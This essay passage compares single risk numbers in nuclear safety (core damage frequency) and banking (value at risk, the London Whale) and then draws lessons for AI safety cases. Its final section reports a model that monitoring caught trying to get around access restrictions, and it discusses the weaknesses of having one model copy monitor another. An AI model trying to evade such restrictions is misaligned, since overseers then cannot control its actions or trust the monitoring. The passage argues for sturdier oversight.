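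People come to rely on numbers so easily partly because numbers are useful. People in a large organisation can use them to compare results without sharing the same background, and to tell when a project has succeeded. A team without any score would struggle to coordinate or to notice that it was failing. But people who joined the field for the visible wins that Apart hoped for may be the least willing to give up a measure that has stopped working.

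Nguyen's work on games suggests a safer way to use a score. Players can care intensely about winning for an hour and then put the goal away, because they chose it for the sake of the game and never mistook it for their real purpose. A research team could likewise optimise a benchmark for a fixed period and then ask, before the next round, whether the work had made anyone safer. The team should put that question partly to people with no stake in the score, since those who spent the period raising it are the most likely to have forgotten why they chose it.

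## Single risk numbers in nuclear safety and banking

Nuclear regulators and banks have relied on single risk numbers for decades. Nuclear accidents and bank losses have tested these numbers, and regulators in both fields now use other measures alongside them.

### How engineers calculate core damage frequency

The main risk number for a nuclear plant is its core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents a year that would overheat and severely damage the reactor's fuel. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission counts only accidents that damage enough of the core to harm people outside the plant if radioactive material escaped. Its benchmark is one in 10,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). A hundred reactors that just met the benchmark would average one such accident a century.

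Engineers can't measure the frequency of such a rare event at a single plant, so they calculate it from the frequencies of more common events. An event tree starts with a disturbance, such as a loss of grid power, and branches each time a safety system might work or fail. A fault tree starts with the failure of one safety system and works backwards to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it.

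Suppose a plant loses grid power once in 20 years on average and has two backup generators, each of which fails to start 2% of the time. If the failures are independent, the fault tree gives a 0.04% chance that both fail. If the staff then have a 10% chance of failing to restore power before the batteries run out, this path through the event tree leads to core damage with a frequency of:

0.05 × 0.0004 × 0.1 = 0.000002 per year

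That is once in 500,000 years. Engineers add up the results for thousands of such paths to get the plant's core damage frequency.

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) explains why the inputs deserve some trust. Plants contain many similar pumps and valves, and these fail often enough for engineers to count the failures. The NRC found that failure rates from operating experience generally agreed with those in earlier assessments. Experts' guesses about how often disturbances would occur turned out to be too high.

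The result is still uncertain. In one of Siu and colleagues' examples, an assessor is 90% sure that a plant's core damage frequency is between one in a million and one in 10,000. The median is one in 100,000, but the mean is 2.7 times as high because a few high values pull it up. The NRC compares the mean with its benchmark, so if two plants have the same median, the one whose engineers are less certain gets the worse figure.

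The core damage benchmark is only a means of protecting the public. The NRC's 1986 safety goals concerned risks to people and included no figure for core damage. One goal was that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of sudden death. According to a staff paper (NRC, 1997), one commissioner suggested a figure of one in 10,000 for core damage at the time, and an advisory committee proposed it the next year as a subsidiary objective. In 2000 the commissioners refused to make preventing core damage a safety goal in its own right. One argument in the voting record (NRC, 2000) was that the agency's mission is to protect the public and the environment, while the operator is responsible for the safety of the reactor itself.

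### The calculated figures and the accident record

Manufacturers calculate very low accident frequencies for their newest reactor designs. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, published by WISE International, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, quotes the French company Areva's estimate of one core-damage accident in 1.6 million years for its EPR reactor.

By the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the world's commercial reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. Three major accidents had damaged the cores of five reactors: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi. That is one damaged core per 2,900 reactor-years, or one accident per 4,800 reactor-years, approximately.

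| Frequency, if the same for every reactor | Accidents expected in 14,500 reactor-years | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.45 | 18% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.145 | 0.05% |

Three accidents are therefore unsurprising if the average reactor only just met the NRC's benchmark, but very hard to reconcile with an average ten times better. Counting smaller accidents that melted some fuel, such as those at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980, would make the record look worse.

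Siu and colleagues object that this calculation treats all reactors as interchangeable, even though Chernobyl's design was very different from that of American plants and operators everywhere made improvements after each accident. SGR's *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy* partly supports this objection, finding that accidents, including many less serious than core damage, became much rarer after Chernobyl. But their frequency has stayed roughly constant since then, which is harder to reconcile with continuous improvement.

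Critics also argue that the calculations leave things out. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* says that the calculations predict events poorly and underrate small incidents that cascade into large ones. In the generator example, suppose a flood or another shared cause disables both generators in an extra 0.2% of grid failures. The chance of losing both rises from 0.04% to 0.24%, so this path to core damage becomes six times as likely. A third generator would make this path 50 times less likely if all failures were independent, but if the shared cause disables that generator too, adding it removes only about a sixth of the risk.

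At Fukushima, too, systems that were supposed to back each other up failed together. An earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators and much of the electrical equipment.

Engineers knew about shared causes long before 2011, and Siu and colleagues note that the Reactor Safety Study highlighted them in 1975. But a plant's risk calculation can still omit a known type of danger. The 1975 study contained little about fires, even though one had just damaged the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and detailed fire models came later. Around 1990, a French study found that core damage could be about as frequent while a reactor was shut down or at low power as at full power. An assessment of such a plant that covered only full power would have missed about half the risk.

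Siu and colleagues say that these assessments don't predict the future, so one unlikely accident doesn't prove them wrong. That is fair, but it makes a low figure hard to test, which is a reason to take the accident record seriously despite its faults. The record is the better check on the industry's overall claims, while the calculation is more useful for deciding what to fix at a particular plant. The 1975 study found that small pipe breaks could be more dangerous than the large ones designers had concentrated on. Later studies drew attention to the danger of losing all alternating-current power, and in 1988 the NRC required plants to be able to withstand such a loss for a set time. Both findings would have been useful even if the estimated total frequency was wrong by a factor of ten.

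### Several layers of protection

The NRC doesn't base its decisions on the calculated risk alone. It also considers whether the plant follows existing rules, monitors its equipment, and has wide safety margins and defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection that don't all depend on one another. One NRC policy paper says the purpose of the safety goals is "not to make specific licensing decisions".

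Three Mile Island and Chernobyl show why core damage frequency is not enough on its own. Each counts as one damaged core, but Three Mile Island's strong containment building held in nearly all of the radioactive material, while Chernobyl had no comparable building and contaminated large parts of Europe. A designer who cared only about core damage frequency could save money by leaving out the containment building without changing the number. The NRC therefore uses a second measure, the frequency of large releases that happen before people nearby can take protective action. It also sets minimum standards for preventing accidents and for limiting their effects, so a plant can't make up for weak containment with a very reliable cooling system.

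Extra layers also guard against mistakes in the calculation. If engineers overlook a way for the core to overheat, the containment may still protect the public, unless the overlooked cause damages the containment too.

### Value at risk

Banks faced a similar problem with value at risk (VaR), which they have used to limit the risks their traders take and to calculate how much capital they need against losses. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, describes VaR as the "worst expected loss" over a given period at a given level of confidence. This is easily mistaken for the most a bank could lose. If a portfolio has a one-day VaR of $10 million at 95% confidence, the bank expects to lose no more than $10 million on 95 days out of 100, but VaR does not measure how much it could lose on the other five.

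| | Portfolio A | Portfolio B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the best 95 days | At most $10 million | At most $10 million |
| Losses on the worst five days | $20 million each | Four of $20 million, one of $920 million |
| VaR at 95% confidence | $10 million | $10 million |
| Average loss on the worst five days | $20 million | $200 million |

A trader with a VaR limit of $10 million could move from A to B without exceeding it. Selling insurance against rare events adds risk that VaR misses, because the seller collects a small payment on most days and the occasional huge loss falls beyond the cut-off. So VaR is open to Goodhart's law even when everyone calculates it correctly.

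### JPMorgan's change of model

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase also had trouble with the calculation. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its spare deposits, had built up enormous positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Other traders called the man behind many of these trades the London Whale because his positions could move the market. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, a March 2013 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that the portfolio had tripled in three months, from $51 billion to $157 billion.

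In January 2012 the office exceeded its VaR limit and pushed the whole bank over its own limit for four days. At the end of the month, the bank adopted a new VaR model for the office, which cut the office's reported VaR from $132 million to $66 million. This put the office back within its limit and let its traders take on more risk, although its existing positions were no safer.

The bank later found that staff ran the model on spreadsheets and copied in data by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, which probably made the market look half as volatile as it was. On 10 May JPMorgan went back to the old model and raised the VaR it had reported for the office in the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The trades eventually lost at least $6.2 billion.

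The loss was 94 times the lower VaR and 47 times the higher one. These ratios don't fairly test either model, because VaR covered a single day and the losses built up over months. The old model would have kept the office's VaR over its limit and made further trades harder to justify, though it would not have shown how much the bank could lose.

Other measures did show the danger. According to the Senate inquiry, the office broke its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. Another measure, which estimated possible losses over a year, reached $6.3 billion early in 2012, very close to the final loss. A risk manager in the office wrote that the figures looked like "garbage". JPMorgan had several limits besides VaR, but they did little good because breaking one did not force anyone to stop trading.

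### Expected shortfall

CMS's *BIS* (2012) reports that the Basel Committee proposed replacing VaR in its capital rules on 3 May 2012, a week before JPMorgan announced its London Whale losses. Those losses therefore can't have been the reason for the proposal. BIS's *Revised market risk framework* traces the change to the financial crisis that began in 2007, when banks had far too little capital against their trading losses.

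The Committee replaced VaR at 99% confidence with expected shortfall at 97.5%. Expected shortfall is the average of all losses beyond the VaR cut-off. In the bottom row of the table above, portfolio B's expected shortfall is ten times A's. If losses follow a bell curve, the old and new measures are almost equal, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations. For banks with heavy-tailed losses, the new measure is noticeably higher than the old one, so they need more capital.

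The new rules also deal with positions that are hard to sell. FindKnowDo's *Basel Committee Tightens Capital Requirements for Market Risk* explains that the old rules assumed the same ten-day period for all assets, while the new ones vary it by how easily a bank can sell each type. A bank can't get out of a position as large as the London Whale's in a few days without moving the price against itself.

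Expected shortfall is harder to check than VaR, though. A bank can test a 99% VaR by counting the days on which it lost more. It should see two or three in a year of 250 trading days, and ten would be strong evidence that the model was wrong. Expected shortfall depends on the size of rare losses, which the bank may not have seen yet. Someone who watched portfolio B for 50 days would have a 61% chance of never seeing the $920 million loss, and would then probably conclude that B was no worse than A. *In-depth introduction*, an article on Risk.net, notes that regulators wanted to keep testing models with VaR even as they replaced it in the capital rules. It makes sense to use one number for covering extreme losses and another for testing the model, although this seemed odd to some people.

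Neither measure prevents a bank from adopting a faulty model that makes its risk look smaller. Someone outside the trading office has to check the model. In 2018 the Basel Committee proposed changes to the test of whether a bank's model properly reflects the risks of each trading desk.

### What AI developers have and lack

The NRC can use core damage frequency because it has defined the event, engineers have counted how often the parts fail, outsiders can review the calculation, and plants must meet other requirements whatever the result. OpenAI has admitted that its safety cases would have difficulty matching this standard.

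AI developers can define narrow events, such as a model getting around a restriction on its access, even though people disagree about what counts as doom. They also have some failure data, such as the rate at which Anthropic's monitoring caught Mythos Preview trying to get around restrictions. That rate is the nearest thing in AI to a failure rate for pumps, but it may not hold for the next model. Using one copy of a model to monitor another is a little like putting both backup generators in the same basement, because the copies share weaknesses.

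Outside review of AI has begun, but it is weaker than in nuclear power. The assessors that OpenAI appointed in November work under agreements with the company, whereas the NRC has legal power to refuse a licence. OpenAI's guidelines include limits, such as vetoes and automatic pauses, that apply alongside any overall rating. JPMorgan's experience is a reason to ask how often a limit has actually stopped a training run, and whether anyone raised the limit afterwards.

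New monitoring software could halve the number of recorded attempts without making the AI model any safer, just as JPMorgan's new risk model halved its reported VaR. A developer that publishes failure rates and changes its monitoring software should therefore run the old and new versions side by side for a few months and publish both results.
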